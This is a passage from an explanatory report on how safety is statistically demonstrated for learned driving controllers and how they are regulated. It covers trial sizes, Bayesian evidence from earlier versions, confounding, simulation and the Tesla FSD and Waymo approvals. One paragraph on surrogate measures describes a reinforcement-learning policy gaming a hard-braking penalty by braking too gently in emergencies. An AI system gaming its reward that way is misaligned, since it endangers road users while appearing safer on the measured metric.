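If a long record establishes the incumbent's rate exactly, the candidate's arm needs about 680 events instead of 1,360, because only one of the two counts is then uncertain. The requirement falls much further if the candidate is actually safer. If its true rate is 20% below the incumbent's, the trial with a 10% margin needs only a tenth of the exposure. Kalra and Paddock briefly mention this option, for a society willing to accept cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers but are probably better. Their calculations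 are for the stricter claim that the cars are better. Showing this for deaths, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles if the fleet is 20% safer and 215 billion if it is 5% safer.

All these figures depend on the assumption that events are independent. If one software fault causes forty events on the same afternoon, the tester has learned about only one fault. If clustering doubles the variance of the count relative to a Poisson distribution, the trial needs twice the exposure.

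### Letting earlier evidence count

Engineers usually know something about a controller before its trial starts, and Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. They express their initial uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it as evidence comes in. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for something like a car's fatality rate. Conservative Bayesian inference instead requires only a few statements that the engineers can defend. Of all the priors that agree with those statements, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

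An example from Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, shows the possible saving. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car's chance of a fatal event is at most $10^{-10}$ per mile. They want to be 95% confident that it is no more than $10^{-8}$, roughly the human rate. In the worst case allowed by their belief, the rate is exactly $10^{-10}$ with probability 90% and just above $10^{-8}$ with probability 10%. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Clean miles are slightly more likely with the better car, so $n$ of them multiply the odds by about $e^{(10^{-8}-10^{-10})n}$, and

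$$n=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{9.9\times10^{-9}}\approx 75.5\text{ million miles}.$$

The rule of three would require 300 million clean miles. How much a prior reduces that number depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. Engineers who began at 50% confidence would still need 297 million clean miles, so their prior would save them only 3 million.

#### A system thought to be better

The incumbent's record may provide some of such confidence if there are good reasons to think that the new system is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much that record can contribute. One of their examples is a system that must shut down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on a demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act.

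They assume that both systems do the same job in the same environment, and that each demand is an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. The assessor then states a confidence $c$ that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's, and a confidence $1-\alpha$ that the old system's failure probability is at most some value $p$. The assessor assumes nothing else about the new system.

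Suppose $c$ is 90%, $1-\alpha$ is 99% and $p$ is 0.001. The two beliefs can be wrong on separate occasions, so both are certain to hold together only with probability 89%. In that case the new system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the remaining 11%, nothing the assessor has said prevents it from failing every time. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

$$0.89\times0.001+0.11\times1\approx0.111,$$

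which is 111 times the bound for the old system. An assessor who is fairly sure of an improvement can thus claim very little before testing the new system.

Tests remove most of this pessimism, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. The worst-case figure falls to 0.0051 after 10 demands without a failure, and to 0.00104 after 1,000. But it never drops below 0.001, however long the tests continue, because the assessor said only that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and that the new one is no worse. Both statements are true if both failure probabilities are exactly 0.001.

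An assessor who knows the old system in detail can do better by stating a full distribution for its failure probability. The limit then depends on how much the assessor doubts the improvement. The table gives worst-case expected failures per million demands when the old system's failure probability follows a particular beta distribution with a mean of about 1,000 per million.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident it is no worse |
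|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 538 |
| 10,000 | 261 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 39 |
| Limit, however many tests | 105 | 10 |

The limit of 105 per million comes from the assessor's 10% doubt that the new system matches the old one. Under this distribution, there is also a 10% chance that the old system's failure probability is below 105 per million. In the worst case, the doubt applies exactly when the old system is this good, so that possibility cannot count in the new system's favor. Reducing the doubt to 1% lowers the limit about tenfold.

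An assessor who is only moderately confident that the new system is an improvement may gain nothing from the old system's record. With a slightly different beta distribution and 90% confidence in the improvement, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 clean tests to claim a failure probability of 114 per million. A classical calculation that ignores the old system supports the same figure at 99% confidence after 40,394 clean tests. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an expected value and the second is a confidence limit. With complete confidence in the improvement, the old record does help, and 100,000 clean tests support a claim that would take 175,000 under the classical calculation.

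The paper also warns against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This looks cautious but can understate the expected failures. For the slightly different distribution, updating that prior with 100,000 clean tests gives about 9 expected failures per million, while the true worst case is 26. The prior allows for the new system being as terrible as the old one might have been, but testing quickly rules out terrible systems. The new system might instead be mediocre wherever the old one would have been terrible. A mediocre system is an improvement, but it can pass many more tests before failing, so it takes more testing to rule out.

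The limits disappear if there is a real chance that the old system has no faults. Engineers can sometimes argue this for reactor protection software, which is simple enough to analyse exhaustively, but it's hard to see how anyone could argue it for a neural network that drives a car.

The confidence $c$ is also hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had expressed it as a number. They suggest basing it on evidence such as how often past bug fixes made software worse, or on an architecture that adds an independent safety monitor to the old system. Retraining a network has unpredictable side effects, so it is a weaker basis than either. As an example of misplaced confidence, they cite the reuse of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform on Ariane 5. Engineers believed the new environment would be no more demanding, but Ariane 5's first flight, in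 1996, ended in an explosion.

#### From one version to the next

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. A car whose software changes every few weeks would therefore have to start collecting evidence again after each release. Salako and colleagues consider the rule too strict, since small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. Their 2021 paper counts the old version's failure-free miles directly as evidence for the new version, combined with a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

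More clean miles from the old version do not always reduce the number the new version needs. In the example above, 75.5 million clean miles were enough for a car assessed by itself. If the old version has driven only a little, the worst-case calculation requires even more than that from the new one, despite 95% confidence that it is an improvement. As the old version's clean record grows from 10 million to a billion miles, the requirement mostly falls, in some cases to zero. Beyond about 10 billion miles, it climbs again without limit. A record that long would be evidence that the old version was almost perfect, and the assessor's statements do not rule out that the new version is bad in exactly that case. The requirement climbs because those statements were too weak, and a better description of why the new version should be an improvement would help more than extra miles.

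*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the method to vehicles that their developers keep improving. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) adds prior confidence that the system has no faults, which makes the old record more useful when there are few data after a change. The most recent extension, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), considers a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and is about to drive in spring and summer, when dangerous conditions are rarer. With 90% confidence that the new season is no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The car itself does not change in this example, and the paper leaves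 software updates to future work.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing, and that data from earlier versions will probably be unusable for learned components because nobody can explain the models well enough. This seems right for a network retrained from scratch, but is less convincing for a release that changes only the route planner, provided the developer can show that the rest of the software is the same.

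Another response is to limit the possible harm while safety is still uncertain. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose rolling out a vehicle in stages, using safe operation at each stage as evidence for moving to the next. A short clean record from a small fleet can justify running a slightly larger fleet for a limited period, long before anyone can show that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers.

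### Counting frequent events instead

Testers can shorten a trial by counting a surrogate measure, such as hard braking, instead of crashes. If hard braking occurs 1,000 times per million kilometres and crashes occur once, the 1,360 events needed for a 10% margin would occur in 1.36 million kilometres instead of 1.36 billion. The result applies to crashes only if the relationship between hard braking and crashes is the same under both controllers.

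A simple equation shows what has to stay the same. Let $h$ be the rate of hard braking, $q$ the chance that a hard-braking event ends in a crash, and $u$ the rate of crashes in which nobody braked hard. The crash rate is

$$\lambda=hq+u.$$

Suppose human drivers brake hard 1,000 times per million kilometres, one in 2,000 of these events ends in a crash, and another $u=0.5$ crashes happen without hard braking. The total is $0.5+0.5=1.0$ crashes per million kilometres. An automated car brakes hard only 600 times over the same distance, but partly because it overlooks some obstacles, which raises $u$ to 0.9. Its total is $0.3+0.9=1.2$, so crashes rise by 20% even though hard braking falls by 40%.

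A fall in hard braking therefore predicts fewer crashes if the car gets into fewer dangerous situations and still brakes when it needs to. Testers can check that it still brakes by putting obstacles in its path on a test track. They can also check whether crashes fell along with hard braking in earlier releases, if there were enough crashes to compare. Data from human drivers are a poor substitute, since a person who often brakes hard is probably following other cars too closely, while an automated car may be misclassifying plastic bags as rocks.

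Training can also break the link between a measure and safety. If the reward in reinforcement learning penalises hard braking, the policy may reduce it in any way that increases the reward, including braking too gently in an emergency. A measure used in the reward is then weak evidence of safety, even if it was a good predictor before. A similar problem arose in medicine in the late 1980s, when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were found to increase deaths.

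The strength of the evidence also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log that records only "failure" lumps together needless interventions and missed dangers. The paper finds that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better labels are hard to get, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation.

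### Comparing like with like

Confounding occurs when something that affects the risk of harm, such as the type of road, also differs between the two controllers being compared. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and drive half their miles in each. An automated system crashes 20% more often in both places, at 1.2 and 4.8 crashes per million miles, but does 90% of its driving on motorways. Its overall rate is 1.56 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 for human drivers, so it appears safer even though it is worse in both places.

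| | Motorway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Automated system | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |

Overall, the automated system appears 38% safer. Collecting more data would make this misleading figure more precise but would not correct it. Critics have said that Tesla's published comparisons of its driver-assistance software with ordinary driving are misleading in the same way.

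Analysts can correct for road type by weighting both controllers' rates to the same mix of roads. With equal shares, the automated system's rate becomes 3.0, which is 20% above the human rate. Analysts can also correct for weather, time of day or the age of the car, but only if they have recorded them for both groups. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, give the difficulty of building a like-for-like human baseline as one reason why "safer than a human driver" is too simple a test.

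Crash statistics for human drivers also have problems. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries may go unreported, although they note that the evidence conflicts. An automated fleet that records every minor collision would look worse than it is by comparison. American road deaths also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so a new automated car should be compared with people driving new cars. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and excluding them would lower the rate that the automated car has to match.

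Random assignment accounts for both recorded and unrecorded differences. A city could toss a coin each week to decide whether a junction runs its old or its new signal program, then compare the two sets of weeks. This is much harder with cars, because owners choose when to switch the automation on.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce overnight as many dangerous situations as a fleet encounters in a decade, especially if testers choose the scenarios. If testers instead sample scenarios at their natural frequency, and a policy crashes in one scenario per million, they need about 100 million runs to estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

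Importance sampling needs far fewer. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution $q(y)$ in which dangerous ones are common, and then correct for having done so. If $p(y)$ is the natural frequency of scenario $y$ and $I(y)$ equals 1 when the policy crashes, the estimated crash rate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}I(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Suppose the policy crashes only when another car cuts in very closely. Such cut-ins occur in one scenario per 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of them. Testers can simulate only close cut-ins and count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. About 10,000 of these runs give the same precision as 100 million runs sampled from all scenarios.

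However, the testers must know which scenarios lead to crashes, and with a learned policy they may not. Suppose the policy also crashes once per million ordinary scenarios, perhaps when low sun hits a white lorry. The true crash rate is then twice the estimate, but runs confined to cut-ins will never reveal this. Even if 100 of 10,000 runs were ordinary scenarios, a crash among those 100 would be very unlikely, and without one the estimate would still look precise. If one did occur, it would count about a million times as much as a cut-in crash and completely change the estimate.

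The cross-entropy method searches for the dangerous scenarios automatically. The program runs a batch, keeps the scenarios that came closest to a crash, shifts $q$ towards them and repeats. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied both techniques to complete automated driving systems, but that such approaches typically depend on validated simulation models or other detailed inputs. The search can also settle on one kind of crash and overlook another. (Similar weights appear in methods that estimate a policy's return from logged data.)

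In stress testing, testers make difficult types of situation more frequent than they are in service, and they do not need to know the exact frequencies. If they have identified the difficult types correctly, and each type is as hard in the test as in service, the failure rate in service should be no higher than in the test. Salako and colleagues show how to treat this as another case of "no worse", with a stated doubt about whether the testers have identified the difficult situations correctly.

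Testers can also run the current controller and its proposed replacement through identical simulated scenarios. The comparison then depends only on the scenarios in which exactly one of them crashes, which removes much of the random variation. Some of the simulator's errors also cancel because they affect both controllers, as when its roads are too slippery. Errors that affect only one controller remain. For example, unrealistic camera images can mislead a learned vision system but make no difference to a simulated human driver that receives the exact position of every car.

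## How are driving systems approved and updated?

No trial of practical length can show that a driving system kills fewer people than human drivers do, so authorities also look at how its maker designs, tests and monitors it. In the European Union, an authority makes this assessment before sale and issues a type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules meant to work under both arrangements. Two months earlier, the Dutch vehicle authority had approved Tesla's neural-network driver-assistance software by granting exemptions from older rules.

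### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems because countries belong to two different agreements. The draft UN Regulation 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement, such as the EU countries, the UK and Japan, which recognise one another's type approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Countries that voted for its text, Global Technical Regulation 26, have to start their own procedures for turning it into national law.

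According to Connected Automated Driving, the central principle is that a system must not create unreasonable risks and must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". That standard is stricter than matching the average driver.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulator is credible. After release, it must continuously monitor and report how the vehicles perform, using data that each vehicle records. All of this goes into a safety case.

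Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Developers could train a system to pass a fixed set of tests, and no such set would cover most of what happens on a public road. The drawback is that no agreed number defines "competent and careful". In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that standard, allowing for national differences. The explanation could be based on a reference driver or on behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

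UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, contains a reference driver. When another car cuts in, this imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower. The gap that the reference driver needs to avoid a crash is about

$$10\times(0.4+0.75+0.3)+\frac{10^2}{2\times7.6}\approx21\text{ metres},$$

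where the 0.3 seconds allow for the gradual build-up of braking. A system that hits a car cutting in 25 metres ahead fails the comparison. One that hits a car cutting in 15 metres ahead does not, because the reference driver would have hit it too.

Such a model tests how a system reacts in scenarios that someone has already thought of. It cannot show how often the system gets into those scenarios, or whether the system makes mistakes that no careful driver would make. A behaviour-based approach would presumably describe what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars, and check that the system does the same. The forum may adopt a guidance document for both texts in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

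Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The second aim covers effects that a comparison between drivers misses, for example if cheap robotaxis attract people from trains and put more cars on the road. The French GAME principle excludes changes in how people travel from its comparison.

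Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the date of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

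### Software updates and learning in service

An approval covers a vehicle type as the authority examined it, but some manufacturers now change their vehicles' software every few weeks. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have an audited procedure for updating software. For each update, the manufacturer identifies the target vehicles, checks that the update is compatible with their other systems, and decides whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or issue a new one. An identification number links the car's software to its approval.

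This procedure works only if the manufacturer can tell what an update affects. That is realistic for a new map display, but a retrained driving network may react differently to any camera image, so the safe assumption is that the update affects every approved driving function. It is less clear how much testing should follow. In May 2026, the UN working group on automated driving still listed "system updates and thresholds" as a subject for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

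Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including any change to its configuration parameters. If a company retrains a network and sends the new weights to its cars, those weights are clearly an update under this definition. A car that learned in service would change its own weights without receiving a package, and after a few weeks every car might have a different policy.

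The UN duty to manage safety throughout the system's life would still apply to a car whose driving policy changes daily, but it is hard to see how the manufacturer could keep its safety case valid. Type approval therefore suits companies that collect data from their fleets, retrain centrally and release frozen versions.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, after more than 18 months of testing. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, in towns and on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. The RDW stressed that they remain responsible for the car. The approval is therefore for a system supervised by a driver, which the new UN rules on automated driving do not cover.

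Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of the evidence for the approval, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates good human driving, so it is closer to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, governs driver-assistance systems of this kind, but FSD could not comply with all of it. "End-to-end" systems use one large model to turn sensor data into driving commands. According to *ADAS L2 developments* (2026), by Gouweleeuw and Mostert of the RDW, such systems may be unable to comply fully because engineers sometimes cannot hold the model to specific limits and conventional tests are hard to repeat with it.

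Tesla asked for five exemptions:

- FSD may start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as the car can monitor them visually.
- It may do the same on other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if the car has just detected that the driver is distracted.
- It may exceed the limit on sideways acceleration.
- It may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

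Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows such exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology conflicts with existing rules, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and present test results that prove this.

#### Equivalent to what?

Under Article 39, the new technology must provide as much safety as the requirements from which it is exempt. The natural baseline for comparison would therefore be an assistance system that fully complies with Regulation 171. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW instead compared European test cars running FSD with the most recent Teslas without it. This comparison can show whether adding FSD to a modern car makes driving more dangerous, which is arguably what matters most to other road users, but not whether a lane change started by the car is as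 safe as one made under the existing requirements.

The RDW also compared FSD with other driver-assistance systems. In April, it said that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than the others, but in June it said only that FSD was "at least as safe".

#### The American collision record

Most of the data come from North America, where Tesla's customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD between January and October 2025. Tesla counts a collision as "major" if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so collisions where the driver took over just before impact still count. The RDW took part in a months-long audit of these data.

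The table compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The rates are major collisions per million miles, and each ratio is the FSD rate divided by the manual rate before it.

| Road type | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Ratio | Manual, Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
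| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
| Local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.96 |

Across all North American roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. But 63% of its miles were on motorways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. The reduction falls to 48% when both groups are weighted to the manual drivers' mix of roads. Tesla also compares FSD with its older cars that lack active safety features, and finds reductions of 71 to 90%. This comparison is less useful for the approval because it mixes the effect of FSD with that of a newer car.

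European drivers have fewer collisions than American drivers, and FSD has little or no advantage over the Europeans on two of the four road types. On motorways, the rates are practically equal, although Tesla claims that FSD has the lower rate on every road type. On local roads, the difference is not statistically significant. The non-inferiority formula gives 95% upper limits of 1.18 for the motorway ratio and 1.23 for the local-road ratio, so FSD would pass a non-inferiority test on both road types with a 25% margin but fail with a 10% margin.

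This comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage in one respect, because FSD was driving on American roads, where manual drivers also crash more. A more serious problem is that the RDW itself says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the 1.9 billion miles are mostly evidence about a different version.

#### The European evidence

Tesla reports 793,000 miles of FSD driving in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is

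$$\frac{3}{0.793}\approx3.8\text{ collisions per million miles}.$$

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 1.0 collision per million miles on the same mix of European roads, including minor collisions. They would have had a 44% chance of covering 793,000 miles without a collision, and a system with three times as many collisions would still have had a 9% chance. The same dashboard elsewhere gives a total of 993,940 miles, but this lowers the upper limit on the system's collision rate only to 3.0 per million miles. Lowering it to the manual rate would take about 2.9 million collision-free miles.

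Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. It had not trained FSD on these routes and chose them for their roundabouts, trams, cyclists and other difficulties. Each encounter with a feature such as a crossing or traffic light counted as a test, and FSD failed if the safety driver had to intervene. FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests, with no safety-critical events.

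These tests are not all independent. They come from 611 runs over six routes, about 23,000 kilometres in all, so FSD often met the same junction a hundred times or more. FSD failed 2,267 tests, or 1%. If each failure was a separate intervention, the driver stepped in about once every 10 kilometres, but Tesla may have counted one intervention as two failures, one for the junction and one for its traffic light. FSD failed 846 tests at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs, about 7% of the stop-sign tests. Ordinary driving should need fewer interventions because the routes concentrate difficult places. There were no safety-critical events, but that result is for FSD and a trained driver together.

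RDW staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. The authority's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics independently, and the authority checked how the company had collected the data. Track and road tests like these can reveal dangerous driving behaviour or show that the car fails to notice a distracted driver, but they are far too short to measure a collision rate.

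Dutch customers soon drove farther than all the European tests combined. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. At the collision rate for manual driving, that distance would produce about 15 collisions, three or four of them major. If there were none, this would be strong evidence that FSD with an ordinary driver is safer than manual driving. But the RDW does not define a relevant incident or say whether FSD was on for the whole distance. Better figures should exist, because the RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually for the time being.

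### Disputes over the evidence

Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and Tesla admits that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose darkness and rain triple the risk of a collision, and drivers do 30% of their manual miles in such conditions but only 5% of their FSD miles. Even if FSD made no difference to safety, its collision rate would be

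$$\frac{0.95+0.05\times3}{0.70+0.30\times3}=\frac{1.10}{1.60}\approx0.69$$

times the manual rate. A bias this large would explain much of the American difference but not all of it, since the ratio on urban collector roads is 0.50. Against European drivers, the ratio on the same roads is 0.84, which a much smaller bias could explain. The fixed routes included rain and night driving, but they had no manually driven comparison group.

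In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group, said that research had found no convincing evidence that driver assistance has safety benefits beyond those of mandatory crash-avoidance technology. Tesla's main comparison partly addresses this, because the manually driven cars also have emergency braking, but it has the selection problem described above. ETSC also asked how the RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months.

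Professional test drivers provide little evidence about this risk, because staying attentive is their job. Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe checked a mirror, window or screen before 92% of right-hand lane changes with FSD, compared with 81% when driving manually. Tesla says demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results. On American motorways, the cars detected signs of fatigue 0.44 times per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 times without it. This comparison covers ordinary customers, but it is valid only if the camera detects fatigue equally well in someone who is steering and someone who is only watching.

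Surrogate measures also favour FSD. Automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often than in manual driving in North America, and 77 to 97% less often in Europe. But as with hard braking, these counts leave out obstacles the car didn't detect. The American collision data are more convincing because an airbag deploys whether or not the cameras detected anything.

#### Speeding

The original European version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving let drivers set a permanent "speed offset" of up to 50%, according to Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l’autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla* (2026). A car could so drive at 75 km/h where the limit was 50, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. Another function adjusted the permitted speed to the surrounding traffic. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on the Commission and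 member states to reject both functions.

Tesla defends the second function by arguing that it corrects misread speed limits and prevents the car from driving dangerously slowly. Tesla examined 680 random European samples in which the car was exceeding the limit it had detected, and in all but 12 the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. The samples show only that the car keeps pace with other traffic. Many European drivers speed, so keeping pace with them is a weak argument for equivalence with a rule that forbids speeding.

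In emails obtained by Reuters, a Swedish official was surprised that Tesla's FSD could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. But a Danish official was impressed by how it handled rush hour in Copenhagen, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*. Tesla later agreed with the German government to cut the maximum offset above the speed limit to 10% and drop the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. In return, Germany would support approval, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

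#### The sealed file

Outsiders cannot settle most of these disputes, because the RDW's test criteria and results are not public. ETSC considers Article 39 the wrong procedure for such an important decision and would prefer to amend Regulation 171 through the UN's open process, according to SicurAUTO's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). The RDW replies that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and that it is as transparent as the law allows. Commercial sensitivity may justify withholding source code or training data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold collision counts, miles driven or the definition of a relevant incident.

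### The vote in Brussels

The Dutch approval is provisional until the EU countries decide whether to extend it to the whole Union. Their experts discussed it in Brussels on 30 June and 6 October without voting. The draft agenda for 15 December is the first to list a "possible vote", although the committee may postpone it again. As of early December 2026, use of the system still depended on national decisions, and the Netherlands and eleven other countries allowed it. Italy, the most recent to do so, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

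Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries represent 28.6%. Adding Germany would raise this to 47.1%, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4%, so at least one more country would still have to agree. A country that allows the system on its own roads may still vote against approval. France's position is unclear. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag says that the government has not taken a public position.

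If the countries reject the proposal, the RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would also lapse. More than 70,000 drivers were using the system by September, so rejection would take it away from many people who had paid for it. If the countries accept the proposal, the Commission has to adapt Regulation 171 to the new technology, so an exemption for one manufacturer can change the rules for everyone. ETSC knows of no case where the committee has rejected an Article 39 proposal.

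Software updates remain under supervision after a driving system is approved. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say the process includes assessing how updates affect the exemptions. This is stricter than a one-off approval, but most of the statistical evidence will soon be about older versions of the software.

### Certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. A company can therefore release new driving software without asking the agency. If the company finds a safety defect, it must report the defect and provide a free remedy, which may be an over-the-air update. Such an update counts as a recall, as does the repair of a faulty part. NHTSA can also open an investigation, as it has into whether FSD runs red lights and fails to detect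 when glare impairs its cameras.

Under this system, more of the evidence comes from customers' driving. That driving produced the 1.9 billion miles that Tesla cites in Europe, but people on American roads bore the risk before anyone knew the collision rate. The company also decides whether to release a new version.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, decides whether to release a new version of its driving system. Before each release, the company assesses the new version against criteria that include cybersecurity, collision avoidance, the predicted risk of collisions, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. A low predicted crash rate is not enough. Because the criteria apply to the new version, Waymo does not have to rely only on crash data from earlier ones. The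 paper gives methods but no numerical thresholds, and Waymo both profits from a release and judges whether it is safe.

Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger, a much stricter standard than the average driver. In 2022, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona and put this model in the place of the driver who had to respond. In simulation, the model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%.

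Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence than Tesla's European record, because Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. By September 2025, the company's own running comparison covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Those 127 million miles are less than half of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than the national rate, and they combine results from many software versions.

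Waymo filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, despite their good average safety record. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo had sent out a correction in November, but the Austin school district reported further violations after it.

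Nobody was hurt in the incidents that led to the recall, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed the fault. The cars shared one policy, so the same mistake could recur across the fleet. Fixing it took more than one update. A European authority might have found the fault before release, but only if someone had thought to test the cars around a stopped school bus.

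## How are controllers replaced in air and road traffic management?

Since March 2025, the EU has allowed airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system whose policy a computer optimised, instead of one whose rules engineers wrote. The replacement took more than a decade and is publicly documented in detail. Road authorities have less experience. A learned policy has set speed limits on a motorway in Tennessee since 2024, but most of the evidence on learned traffic signals still comes from simulators.

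### From TCAS II to ACAS X

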